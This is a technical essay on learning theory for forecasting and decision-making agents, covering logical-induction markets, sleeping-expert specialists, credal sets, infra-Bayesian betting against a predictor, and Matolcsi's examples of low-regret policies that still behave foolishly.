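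The construction also shows why the forecasts need not merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. A bet on a continuous function is nearly settled after finitely many bits. A bet that every even bit will be 0 loses at the first exception, but no finite number of zeros can win it. A gambler could never collect on such a bet, so the market has no way to correct its price.

### Logical induction and additional traders

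Kosoy adapted this construction from logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Those probabilities are prices in a market whose traders are all the betting strategies that an efficient program can carry out. The prices must be set so that no trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. Kosoy replaced the mathematical statements with a sequence of observations, which may be random, and the list of prices with a distribution over whole sequences. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had already published a version of the bookmaker's rule for a single bit in 2005, under the name "defensive forecasting".

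As Garrabrant claimed, adding an uncomputable hypothesis to such a market does not spoil its forecasts for a predictable sub-pattern. One such hypothesis is FAULTY, which predicts the odd bits correctly but gets every fourth even bit wrong. A trader can bet only on the even bits, so FAULTY can't win money from that trader on the odd ones.

FAULTY can still win money from other traders who bet on the odd bits, and use it to push the price of every fourth even bit in the wrong direction. But the other traders' combined budget is finite, and each of these errors transfers money to the trader who bets on the even bits. When the money runs out, FAULTY can no longer move the price. Adding another trader with a limited budget increases the amount that can be lost this way, which may delay learning but can't prevent it.

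### Specialists that abstain

Ordinary learning theory already had a simpler solution. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) studied forecasters that may abstain on some rounds. It called them specialists, and later researchers often call them sleeping experts. When sorting texts by topic, for instance, a specialist might forecast only if a particular word appears.

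At each step, the combined forecaster averages the forecasts of the specialists that are awake, using their current weights. It then updates those weights by Bayes' rule, keeping their sum the same, and leaves the sleeping specialists' weights unchanged.

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) credits Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk with a useful way of analysing this method, which treats every sleeping specialist as making the same forecast as the combined forecaster. This doesn't change the average, and it makes the combined forecaster an ordinary Bayesian mixture, so its total loss exceeds that of any specialist with prior weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. The two losses are equal on rounds when the specialist sleeps, so the same bound applies to the rounds when it is awake.

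*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* also notes that the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance when each specialist will be awake.

Suppose every even place holds a 0, and one specialist forecasts this with certainty but makes no forecast at the odd places. If its prior weight is 1/1000, the combined forecaster's total log loss at the even places is at most about 10 bits over the whole infinite sequence, whatever the odd bits are. Each time it gives a correct 0 a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most nine times, whereas Mnorm has no such guarantee.

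The method also copes with FAULTY. In the earlier sequence, the even bits are all 1. Suppose a specialist that predicts them starts with a weight of 1/1000 and FAULTY starts with the rest. Only FAULTY is awake at the odd places, so the weights don't change there. Each time FAULTY gives the correct even bit a probability of 0.1, the specialist's weight relative to FAULTY's grows tenfold. The combined forecaster gives the correct bit a probability of about 0.10 at FAULTY's first error, 0.55 at the fourth and 0.99 at the sixth.

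Random rules are no harder to learn. If a specialist with weight 1/1000 correctly gives each even bit a 0.9 chance of being 0, the expected sum of squared errors at the even places is at most about 3.5, by the same calculation as for an ordinary mixture. Kusum's proof for the reflective-oracle predictor uses a similar technique. With a finite list of specialists, though, the forecaster needs no oracle, because it doesn't have to be on its own list.

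Forecasters use the method in practice. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses specialised temperature models only when they are likely to do well, and aims to predict as well as they do then. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) uses defensive forecasting to handle specialists, so the market and the specialists are closely related.

For the rule that every even bit is 0, specialists therefore give a stronger guarantee than the 2017 theorem, and the method is easy to run. Kosoy acknowledged that the example is a special case of the older setting if we only want to predict the next observation.

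### What sets can express

A specialist either gives a full probability distribution for the next observation or abstains, whereas a credal set can constrain the distribution without fixing it. If the observations are the numbers 0 to 3, a set can require the next one to be odd and leave open whether it is 1 or 3. In another of Kosoy's examples, there are three possible observations, and the set requires each to have a probability of at least 0.1. This describes any process that we observe through a sensor that reports one of the three values at random 30% of the time.

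Kusum proved a bound for constraints of this kind on bits, where a program computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a 1 after each history. The proof compares the reflective-oracle predictor with a hypothesis that moves each of its forecasts to the nearest point in the permitted interval. For example, if the interval is 0.4 to 0.6 and the predictor's forecast is 0.8, moving the forecast to 0.6 lowers the expected loss by at least 0.15 bits, whichever probability in the interval is the true one. The predictor's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's by at most a fixed number of bits, so it can't keep making such forecasts. If the limits have a k-bit program, the expected sum of the forecasts' squared distances from the interval is at most about 0.35 × (k + C), where C is a constant.

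The argument also works without an oracle for a finite list of interval hypotheses, as long as the list includes fair coin flips. The forecaster looks for a probability p that equals the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts, where each interval hypothesis forecasts the point in its interval nearest to p. For example, suppose one hypothesis puts the chance of a 1 at no more than 1/3, the other is fair coin flips, and each has a weight of 1/2. The solution is p = 5/12, the average of 1/3 and 1/2. If the interval were 0 to 1, the solution would be 1/2, the same as if the first hypothesis were left out.

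Sets can also constrain several future bits jointly. Suppose the bits come in pairs, and the two bits in each pair are always equal. A specialist can predict the second bit after seeing the first, but its guarantee covers only histories that occur. Before the pair begins, the probability of a match also depends on what the forecaster would predict after the value that the first bit doesn't take, and the specialist bound doesn't limit errors in that prediction. Kosoy's theorem shows that, for any fixed number of pairs ahead, the probability the forecaster gives to a match before seeing either bit still tends to 1.

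The third advantage is that an agent that keeps the whole set can decline bets its hypotheses don't support. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, like a Bayesian mixture, makes a definite forecast even for bits that no hypothesis constrains. If it gives the next odd bit an 80% chance of being 1, an agent that trusts it expects to gain $0.60 from an even $1 bet on a 1, although no hypothesis on the list supports that figure. Under S, the same bet has a worst-case value of −$1, so an agent that judges by worst-case value declines it. Diffractor and Vanessa add that an agent whose actions affect what happens next needs to do more than predict a sequence. Its hypotheses have to be sets of environments that respond to those actions.

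### Which sequences belong to a set

These guarantees apply only if the set contains the source, and sets with similar descriptions can contain very different sources. Let R be the set of distributions under which each coin flip has a chance of heads between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever came before. The adversary can choose the coin's bias at each flip within this range, but not how the coin lands. A source that always produces one particular sequence gives each flip a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, so R contains no deterministic sequence, not even one that alternates between heads and tails.

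Suppose we instead require only that the long-run share of heads settle within the range from 1/3 to 2/3. Alternating flips and fair coin flips both qualify. So does the coin with doubling runs, whose share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. That share has no limit, so we can describe the coin with this interval but not with a single long-run frequency.

This constraint rules out nothing in any finite period. If we follow any distribution for a million flips and then alternate forever, the result satisfies the constraint, and we can come as close as we like to the original distribution by waiting longer before we alternate. The set is convex but not closed, and its closure contains every distribution. The 2017 theorem still applies, but every forecaster satisfies its conclusion.

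A constraint on frequency is useful only if it must be met within a specified number of flips. Let B be the set of distributions on which every successive group of three flips is certain to contain one or two heads. B is a credal set, and it contains the alternating sequence. It also allows predictions, since two heads at the start of a group must be followed by a tail. But B excludes fair coin flips, which produce three heads or three tails in a quarter of all groups.

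R and B both keep the long-run share of heads between 1/3 and 2/3, but they support different decisions. Consider a bet that wins $2.50 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Under R, each bet has a worst-case value of about $0.17, so betting on all three flips in a group is worth at least $0.50. The same is true under B, because at least one flip must be heads. But a single bet on the first flip has a worst-case value of −$1 under B, since that flip may be certain to land tails.

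Some guarantees don't depend on choosing the right set. Kusum showed that the reflective-oracle predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it gives infinitely many bits a probability of being 1 between, say, 0.3 and 0.4, the share of those bits that are 1 ends up in or near that range, provided that we give less weight to forecasts near the edges and the total weight grows without limit. If this failed, a hypothesis that shifted those forecasts slightly up or down would outperform the predictor by a margin that grows without limit. But calibration is a weak requirement, because a forecaster that always gives probability 1/2 is perfectly calibrated on the alternating sequence without ever learning the pattern.

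### Predictions that are sets

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, goes a step further and lets the learner's predictions be sets as well. At each step, the learner receives an instance x, such as the history so far, and predicts a set of labels. It then sees one label, y. Each hypothesis h assigns to every instance a set h(x) of permitted labels, and the true hypothesis h* always permits the label that appears. A prediction A is correct if

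y ∈ A ⊆ h*(x).

The learner is overconfident if A leaves out the label that appears, and underconfident if A includes a label that the true hypothesis forbids. If the true hypothesis is that every even bit is 0, predicting {0, 1} is always correct at an odd place but a mistake at an even place, even though one of the two labels is sure to appear.

One of Kosoy's examples is a moving car. The laws of physics limit where the car can be a moment from now, but the driver decides where within those limits it goes. In another example, a program compresses computer code and learns which symbols the language allows next. One could assign probabilities in both cases, but Kosoy argues that their meaning is unclear when the process keeps changing, and that they may be much harder to learn than the set of possibilities.

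The learner never finds out directly that it was underconfident, because it sees only the label and not the permitted set. This makes learning slower than in the ordinary setting, where each instance has one correct label. With 1,000 hypotheses, an ordinary learner can always keep its mistakes to nine or fewer, because each mistake can eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses. In Kosoy's setting, the learner can make as many as 999 mistakes. Suppose that under hypothesis k, place k always has the label 1, while every other place may have either label. A 0 at place k then rules out only hypothesis k, so a mistake may eliminate just one hypothesis.

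In ordinary online learning, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous learning has exactly one more possibility, growth in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors.

The number of mistakes grows at this intermediate rate in an infinite version of the last example, with one hypothesis for every whole number k. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner can predict {0, 1} at each place until it has seen the label 1 there 100 times without a 0, and then switch to {1}. It is underconfident only at the special place, at most 100 times. It can be overconfident only once at each place where it has switched, and fewer than 100 places can appear more than 100 times. It therefore makes fewer than 200 mistakes.

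No learner can do much better. An adversary can go through 100 places in turn, showing each up to 100 times with the label 1 as long as the learner's prediction includes 0. If the learner never drops the 0 at some place, that place turns out to be the special one, and the learner has been underconfident 100 times. If the learner drops the 0, the adversary can show the label 0 and move on to the next place. Either way, the learner makes at least 99 mistakes.

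Linear growth occurs when the hypotheses have too little in common. If each place has one correct label that is unrelated to the labels at other places, an adversary can keep presenting new places and cause a mistake on every round.

The same three rates appear in apple tasting, a problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Kosoy showed how to translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same worst-case number of mistakes. In both problems, a cautious learner misses the feedback that would have corrected it.

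Other researchers ask the learner for a single acceptable label instead of a set. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares learners that see one label after each guess, learners that also find out whether their guess was acceptable, and learners that see the full set of acceptable labels. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) applies the 1997 specialists algorithm to a version with examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

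Kosoy's 2025 results assume that the true hypothesis is on the list and never forbids a label that appears. A single typing error in the computer code would break that assumption. Hypotheses that are sets of probability distributions can allow for such noise. Kosoy and Pathak use these hypotheses for learners that choose actions and earn rewards.

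## Bets on questions chosen by a predictor

A gambler can give the right probability to every answer and still lose money steadily if whoever picks the questions can foresee the bets. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes such a game, in which a Bayesian keeps betting and losing while an infra-Bayesian declines to play.

Each round has two new yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega asks one of them, and the player may bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows both answers and foresees how the player would bet on either question.

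Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with the answers. He therefore expects to gain 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 from any bet. Suppose he always bets on yes. Omega then asks a question with the answer no whenever there is one:

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Wins $1.10 |
| Yes | No | B | Loses $1 |
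| No | Yes | A | Loses $1 |
| No | No | Either | Loses $1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so Bob really loses $0.475 per round on average. Any other fixed pair of bets does just as badly, because both bets would be right only a quarter of the time.

The post calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Bob's loss isn't quite guaranteed, since he wins when both answers are yes. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, allow for losses that occur however things turn out and losses that occur only in expectation under the true probabilities. Bob's loss is of the second kind, but the chance that he has avoided a loss after 100 rounds is less than one in a million. If Omega could choose from ten questions instead of two, Bob would lose 1,023 of every 1,024 rounds on average.

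Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian whose credal set contains every distribution in which the two answers are independent and have even odds, however Omega's choice of question depends on them. Betting on both questions has a worst-case value of −$0.475. Betting on A and refusing B has a worst-case value of −$0.50, because Omega can choose to ask A only when she would lose the bet. Refusing both is worth $0, so she refuses both. She doesn't need to know how Omega predicts her, because the worst case for any plan already accounts for an Omega that predicted it.

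### What Bob would have to believe

As long as Bob believes that his bet doesn't affect the answer, he will keep betting no matter how much he loses. Let p be the probability he gives to yes after hearing the question. He expects to gain 2.1p − 1 dollars from betting on yes and 2.1(1 − p) − 1 dollars from betting on no. Either p or 1 − p is at least 1/2, so he always expects to gain at least $0.05 from the better bet. If he notices that the answer is usually no when he bets on yes, he switches to no, but Omega predicts that too.

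Readers of Kosoy's earlier version of this argument replied that being offered a bet is evidence, since the other side presumably expects to win. That reply works if Omega offers only the bet on "yes", because Bob can lower his probability of "yes" below 1/2.1 (about 48%) and decline. But if Bob can pick either side, lowering his probability of "yes" raises his probability of "no", which makes the bet on "no" look better to him.

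To refuse, Bob needs a hypothesis in which the answer depends on his bet. Under one such hypothesis, JINX, he loses with probability 3/4 whichever way he bets. Suppose he gives JINX a prior weight of 1/1,000 and his original belief the rest. Each loss multiplies the odds of JINX by 1.5, and each win halves them. Bob stops betting once the weight of JINX passes 2/21, or about 9.5%. This takes a little under 40 rounds on average and costs him about $18.

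That drawback is modest, and JINX correctly describes how often Bob wins, but it is wrong about what would have happened had he bet differently. Omega expects Bob to bet on yes and picks the question before he bets, and the answer is no three times in four. If Bob could surprise Omega by betting on no, he would expect to gain $0.575. According to JINX he would expect to lose $0.475, so he never tries. He also has to restrict JINX to Omega's questions, or he will turn down profitable bets with people who pick their questions honestly.

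Bob can thus avoid his losses and remain a Bayesian, but only by believing in what the post calls an odd causal structure. Ingrid does not need such a belief. Her bet does not affect the answers under any distribution in her credal set.

### A coin that Omega cannot foresee

Ingrid can do better than refusing if Omega can't foresee a coin flip. Suppose she flips a fair coin after hearing the question, then bets on yes if it lands heads and no if it lands tails. She is right half the time whichever question Omega asks, so her worst-case value is $0.05. No plan has a higher worst-case value, because Omega could pick the question at random, and then every bet is worth exactly $0.05.

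Bob could also use a coin without changing any of his beliefs. But he expects $0.05 whether he bets on yes, bets on no or follows the coin, so he has no reason to prefer the coin. Kosoy anticipated the use of such ties to defend Bayesianism. She replied that a worst-case policy is indeed optimal for some Bayesian prior, but that other policies can be equally good under that prior, including ones that an adversary can exploit. Here, that prior is Bob's own. The tie would also break if Bob came to think that yes was even 51% likely. He would then expect $0.071 from betting on yes, prefer it to the coin and become predictable again.

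The coin must be close to fair, and Omega must rarely be able to foresee how it will land. If it lands heads 55% of the time and Omega knows this, Omega can favour questions whose answer is no, and Ingrid then loses a quarter of a cent per round on average. If the coin is fair, betting is still worse than refusing when Omega foresees the result in more than 2/21 of rounds.

Ingrid should refuse the bet if her credal set includes distributions under which Omega's choice depends on how the coin will land. She should bet if the set includes only distributions under which the coin is fair and independent of everything Omega does.

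In the AXRP interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesian agents trivially play zero-sum games optimally, because they are pessimistic enough to act as if they were playing one. Omega's game shows that this depends on having a private source of randomness. An agent that has one earns $0.05 per round by playing optimally, but an agent without one can't guarantee itself more than $0.

### Why the 2020 theory has no randomised plans

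As mentioned in the coin game, one reason Diffractor and Vanessa allow only deterministic plans is that a real random number generator may be faulty. Their examples include a nanobot that is too small for a good generator and has to use a fast, insecure one, and a generator that favours 0 in a strong magnetic field. A deterministic plan can still involve consulting the generator and betting accordingly, but the agent can't assume that the generator is perfect.

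The other reason is technical and comes from how the theory handles predictors. In Newcomb's problem, Omega puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the player will also take a second box containing $1,000. The money depends on the player's plan, but an ordinary environment responds only to actions. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore use a set of environments, each with a different prediction built in, and add a fictional rule that the player receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if the prediction turns out to be false:

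| Plan | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Flip a coin | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

A false prediction is never the worst case for either deterministic plan, so the player plans as if Omega were always right and takes one box. Omega is in fact always right about such plans, so the player never expects a Nirvana that fails to arrive. But if the player can decide by flipping a coin, the coin contradicts Omega's prediction half the time, whichever prediction Omega makes, and half of an infinite reward is still infinite. The player would then randomise to collect a reward that does not exist.

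Kosoy told Filan that she introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found that they could replace it with a transition to an empty credal set, which represents an event the hypothesis rules out. The lowest value over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the calculation gives the same result.

Omega's betting game doesn't need this device. The worst case over Omega's choices already includes the choice that exploits Ingrid's plan, so she could evaluate a randomised plan in the usual way. The 2020 theory bans such plans, but worst-case reasoning doesn't require the ban.

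### Sequences that always go against the guess

Omega's trick also works on forecasters of sequences. Putnam's argument, which Sterkenburg calls diagonalization, uses a computable sequence that always goes against the forecast. We call this a diagonal sequence.

Diagonal sequences can be very simple. For example, suppose the forecaster uses Laplace's rule of succession, and the next bit is 1 whenever its forecast is exactly 1/2. The first forecast is 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The forecaster then assigns probability 2/3 to a 1, so the next bit is 0. This brings its forecast back to 1/2, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever.

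The better forecaster in the example of the coin with doubling runs estimates how often each bit repeats the one before, so it would quickly learn to expect the alternation. But it would fail on its own diagonal sequence, which repeats the block 1101. A forecaster that looks for repeated blocks would learn that sequence but fail on another. No computable forecaster can predict every diagonal sequence, even though each one is easy for some computable forecaster.

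Suppose a gambler can bet on either value of each bit at Omega's odds, and always bets on the value forecast as more probable, or on 0 in a tie. On the diagonal sequence for Laplace's rule, this gambler loses every bet, for a total of $1,000 over 1,000 bits, even though each bet had an expected gain of at least $0.05 according to the forecasts. This is a Dutch book in the strict sense, because the loss is certain. A gambler who ignored the forecasts and flipped a fair coin would expect to gain $50 over the same 1,000 bits, because the sequence doesn't depend on the coin.

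A set-based agent is no better at predicting the bits in Putnam's argument. If it had to give a definite probability for each one, it would have its own diagonal sequence, like any other computable forecaster. But it can decline to bet on them, as it can with the unconstrained odd bits in the previous section, whereas a Bayesian like Bob always finds one side of the bet attractive.

The advantage is clearest when only part of the sequence is adversarial. Suppose the even bits are all 0 and the odd bits always go against a gambler's forecasts. Over 2,000 bits, a gambler who knows the rule for the even bits wins $1,100 on them and then loses $1,000 on the odd ones. An agent whose only hypothesis is the credal set for that rule places the same bets on the even bits, declines to bet on the odd ones and keeps the $1,100.

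An agent with several credal hypotheses is more vulnerable because some of those hypotheses may recommend betting on the odd bits. An algorithm also computes the agent's decisions, so an adversary can make the agent lose every such bet. The agent has to stop betting after enough losses to limit the damage.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

A reader of the 2020 post objected that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average one. For example, the reader might have a stroke within seconds, but nobody chooses plans by how well they would work in that case. The corresponding worry in Omega's game is that Ingrid refuses good bets from everyone because anyone might be an Omega.

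Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only within each credal hypothesis, and that one hypothesis in its prior can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke. An agent that learns this hypothesis will plan with that limit in mind. On her account, the agent is pessimistic only about what it cannot learn.

We can test this reply by giving Ingrid two hypotheses. Under FAIR, the choice of question is independent of the answers. RIGGED is her original credal set, which allows any choice. In a single round, betting is worth $0.05 under FAIR and −$0.475 under RIGGED, so she refuses if RIGGED has a weight above 2/21, or about 9.5%. Bob had the same threshold for JINX, so in a single round she is no more cautious than a Bayesian with that hypothesis.

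Ingrid can be much bolder over many rounds. Appel suggested that a sensible agent would occasionally bet on bits that might be unpredictable, and give up if it kept losing. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, and Ingrid considers betting every time until she is $20 down, then refusing for good. Under RIGGED, she loses at most $21. Under FAIR, she has about an 84% chance of never reaching that limit, and her expected gain is more than $400. The plan is therefore better than always refusing, even if she gives RIGGED a weight of 90%. A later section covers proven guarantees of this kind.

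This supports Kosoy's reply, but also shows that the reply requires Ingrid to be able to try the bets many times and survive the losses. She can't learn by watching, because an Omega that foresees a refusal has no reason to cheat and may pick its questions fairly until she starts to bet. For a single bet, or one that could ruin her, she has to rely entirely on her prior.

Another reader asked whether an agent could instead assume the best case within each credal set. Kosoy answered that if an agent using worst-case reasoning can learn its hypotheses, and the world satisfies one of them, then in the long run it earns at least the payoff guaranteed under that hypothesis. Best-case reasoning has no comparable guarantee. In Omega's game, an optimist would expect to earn $0.575 per round by betting, because it assumes Omega picks questions to help, but would lose $0.475.

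That answer justifies worst-case reasoning for someone who wants guarantees, but it doesn't show that the resulting choices are always reasonable. Suppose an agent can't model an opponent but suspects that the opponent chooses 1 slightly more often than 0, with a probability between 0.45 and 0.65. An even $1 bet on 1 has a worst-case value of −$0.10, so the agent declines, although most of the range favours the bet. The agent could add a second hypothesis with a narrower range, from 0.55 to 0.65, under which the bet is worth at least $0.10. It would then accept the bet if the narrower hypothesis had more than half the weight. A prior over credal hypotheses can therefore reduce the pessimism, but it requires a precise probability for each hypothesis, and someone who doubts that we can assign precise probabilities to bits may doubt that we can assign them to hypotheses.

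The reply is weakest on what counts as impossible to learn, because this depends on the agent's hypotheses as well as on the world. Suppose there is one round a day, and Omega picks its questions fairly on weekdays but cheats at weekends. This pattern is easy to spot, but if Ingrid's only hypotheses are FAIR and RIGGED and she follows her plan, she will lose her $20 in about seven months on average and then refuse every bet, including five profitable ones a week.

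## Agents that do well on every hypothesis and badly outside them

Ingrid gave up on a predictor that cheated only at weekends because neither of her hypotheses distinguished weekends from weekdays. Most guarantees in learning theory are similarly limited to worlds that fit one of the agent's hypotheses. In 2023 David Matolcsi, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for three months with Kosoy as his mentor, looked for agents that satisfy such guarantees and still behave foolishly. Most of his examples are in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

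### Learnable classes and traps

Suppose an agent takes an action in each round, then receives an observation and a reward. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. Since the rounds never end, we multiply the reward in round t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1, and scale the total into a weighted average per round. With γ = 0.999, the next thousand rounds or so matter most, and an agent with γ closer to 1 is more patient. Regret is now how far the agent's expected average falls below that of the best policy for the environment.

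A class of environments is learnable if there are policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret in every environment of the class tends to zero as γ approaches 1. When γ is close to 1, the agent can explore with little regret, because a thousand bad rounds hardly matter out of a million. Gelb covers this classical theory in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, the second part of the 2025 series.

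Some classes are not learnable. Suppose that in one environment, choosing X in the first round leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and any other choice leads to 0 forever. In a second environment, these rewards are swapped. An agent that starts with X with probability q has a regret of about 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. One of these is at least 1/2, however patient the agent is. Learning theorists call an action with irreversible consequences a trap, and the most obvious example is an action that kills the agent. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps, so Matolcsi considers only learnable classes.

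A bandit is an environment in which the probabilities of the observations depend only on the current action, as with a row of slot machines. Any class of bandits is learnable, because the agent can mostly take the action that has given the best rewards so far and try the others less and less often. A richer class consists of environments with finitely many hidden states, where the agent sees only a signal of the current state. This class is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

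A Bayesian agent has a prior over the class and can aim for a low average regret. If the class is countable and the prior gives every environment positive weight, the average regret tends to zero exactly when the regret in each environment does. For example, a policy with an average regret of $0.001 can't have a regret above $0.10 in an environment with a weight of 0.01. The Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward under the prior, therefore learns any learnable class of this kind.

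### Two foolish policies with low regret

In Matolcsi's first example, the agent chooses between X, which is free, and Y, which costs $1. It then observes a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on its reward, so X is always better. The agent's hypotheses are all bandits, and its policy is to play Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, then play X forever after the first exception.

In a bandit, the alternating pattern soon breaks. If Y produces a 1 with probability p, the expected number of times the agent plays Y is (2 − p)/(1 − p + p²), which is 2 for a fair coin and never more than about 2.2. The policy's expected loss over its lifetime is at most about $2.20 in any bandit, so it counts as having learned the class. But if the observations always alternate, it pays $1 every round.

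The pattern doesn't have to be exact. In another version, the agent plays Y if, after n observations, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n pairs of neighbouring observations match. After 10,000 observations, this allows up to 100 matching pairs, whereas a fair coin would produce about 5,000.

Moving to the richer class removes this failure, because two hidden states are enough to produce the alternating sequence. But the agent can still fail on a sequence whose nth observation is 1 if n is square-free and 0 otherwise. A whole number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 10 is square-free but 12 is not. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, so in every environment with finitely many states, the probability of seeing its first n observations shrinks to zero as n grows. A policy can therefore play Y for as long as it sees this sequence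 and still learn the whole class. In *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi describes a version in which the agent guesses every bit wrong, even though every fourth bit is 0.

Matolcsi chose simple sequences that none of the agent's hypotheses describe, because a natural process could well produce one. A policy that failed only on one random-looking sequence would be unlikely to encounter it in the real world.

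Both policies have low average regret under any prior over their class, provided the agent is patient enough, but neither is Bayes-optimal. Y costs money and achieves nothing under any hypothesis, so a Bayes-optimal agent never plays it after a history with positive probability under its prior. Matolcsi admits that his first policy is contrived and that it is hard to see why anyone would end up with it. Still, low regret on a class does not rule such policies out, and it is often all we can prove, because finding the Bayes-optimal policy usually takes too much computation.

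### False promises in Morse code

A Bayes-optimal agent can also go wrong if some of its hypotheses allow its actions to affect what it observes. Suppose Y still costs $1 and X is free, but each 1 the agent observes now costs it $10. Its actions actually have no effect on the observations, so it should always play X. But the observations form a message in Morse code, which says that if the agent plays Y until round 1,000, it will then see 1,000 zeros. The agent complies, but the zeros don't come. A new message then offers 10,000 zeros for playing Y until round 10,000.

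Matolcsi assumes a prior that makes the agent fall for this repeatedly. For each n, the prior gives fairly high weight to a hypothesis on which the promise about round 10ⁿ is true. Every other hypothesis makes such messages very unlikely. Each broken promise refutes one hypothesis, but the next message fits another.

The agent stops complying only when the promised reward is too far away. Suppose it gives the current promise a probability of 1/2. Paying $1 in round t for an even chance of saving $10 in round 10t is worthwhile if 5γ⁹ᵗ > 1, which holds until about round 0.18/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9999, the agent plays Y for about 1,790 of its expected 10,000 rounds. A more patient agent wastes the same share of its life, so the regret doesn't tend to zero. Matolcsi writes that the agent plays Y for most of its life, but his own estimate gives only about 18%.

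None of these hypotheses contains a trap, because each promise concerns a fixed number of rounds, and losing those rounds has little effect on a sufficiently patient agent's total reward. The class is learnable, and the agent fails because the true environment is not in it.

### What a credal hypothesis guarantees

For an agent that acts, a credal hypothesis H is a set of environments. Let V(π, H) be the worst-case value of a policy π over that set. In *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb defines regret and learnability as in the classical theory, but with worst-case values in place of expected rewards. If V*(H) is the highest worst-case value that any policy has under H, the regret of π under H is

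R(π, H) = V*(H) − V(π, H).

A class of credal hypotheses is learnable if there are policies whose regret under every hypothesis in the class tends to zero as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that the true environment lies in H. The agent's expected reward is then at least V(π, H), because that is the lowest value over all the environments in H. Therefore

expected reward ≥ V*(H) − R(π, H).

If a hypothesis H in the class contains the true environment, the agent's expected reward rises to about V*(H) or higher as the regret shrinks. If several hypotheses contain it, the guarantee is the highest of their V*(H) values. The class doesn't need to include an exact description of the environment.

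Matolcsi shows that any class of robust bandits is learnable by the same method as ordinary bandits. The agent mostly plays the action with the best average so far and occasionally tries the others. An adversary who knows this policy gains nothing by treating the agent well at first to mislead it. Suppose action A costs at most $0.50 per round, and the adversary makes action B free for 1,000 rounds and then charges $1 per round. The agent keeps playing B until B's average cost reaches $0.50, which takes another 1,000 rounds, and then switches to A. By then it has paid $1,000 over 2,000 rounds, which is the most it could have paid by always playing A.

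Kosoy proved a similar result for credal hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other no matter what the adversary does. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) study how fast regret can shrink, which the next section covers.

### A guarantee can be true and nearly worthless

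Credal hypotheses don't automatically remove Matolcsi's first failure. Suppose X is again free, Y costs $1 and each 1 costs $10. Each of the agent's hypotheses is an interval for the chance of a 1, which is the same for both actions. The policy that plays Y while the observations alternate still has low regret under every hypothesis.

Let b be the upper end of the interval. An adversary can make a 1 appear with probability b in every round, which costs the agent an average of $10b per round. To keep the agent playing Y, the adversary has to show a 0 in every second round. In each pair of rounds, the adversary then gives up an average of $10b in order to make the agent waste $2 on Y, which is worthwhile only if b is below 0.2. But then each 1 that the pattern requires appears with probability below 0.2, so the pattern soon breaks. Under every interval, the policy's worst-case lifetime cost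 is at most about $2.20 above the optimum.

Matolcsi states this result for all robust bandits, but it fails if the two actions can have different intervals. If X never led to a 1 and Y could lead to either value, the adversary could alternate forever. The policy would then lose $6 per round, while X would have cost nothing.

If the observations alternate, only the interval from 0 to 1 contains the true environment. The highest worst-case value under that hypothesis is −$10 per round. The foolish policy loses $6 per round, so it satisfies the guarantee, although always playing X would have lost only $5.

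### Tighter sets leave less room for error

A more informative hypothesis rules out the worst failure on the square-free sequence. This sequence has a 0 at every multiple of 4 and every multiple of 9. A credal hypothesis with finitely many states can fix those zeros and leave the other two thirds of the places open. An agent that has learned this hypothesis therefore loses at most about $6.67 per round in the long run. About 60.8% of whole numbers are square-free, so the 1s in the actual sequence cost $6.08 per round. Playing Y in every round would raise the loss to $7.08, which is above the guaranteed maximum.

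The agent can still play Y in up to 59% of rounds. Fixing more of the zeros lowers this limit, but the hypothesis has to describe a longer repeating pattern:

| Places fixed at 0 | Length of the pattern | Guaranteed maximum loss per round | Largest share of rounds in which the agent can play Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | $7.50 | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 36 | $6.67 | 59% |
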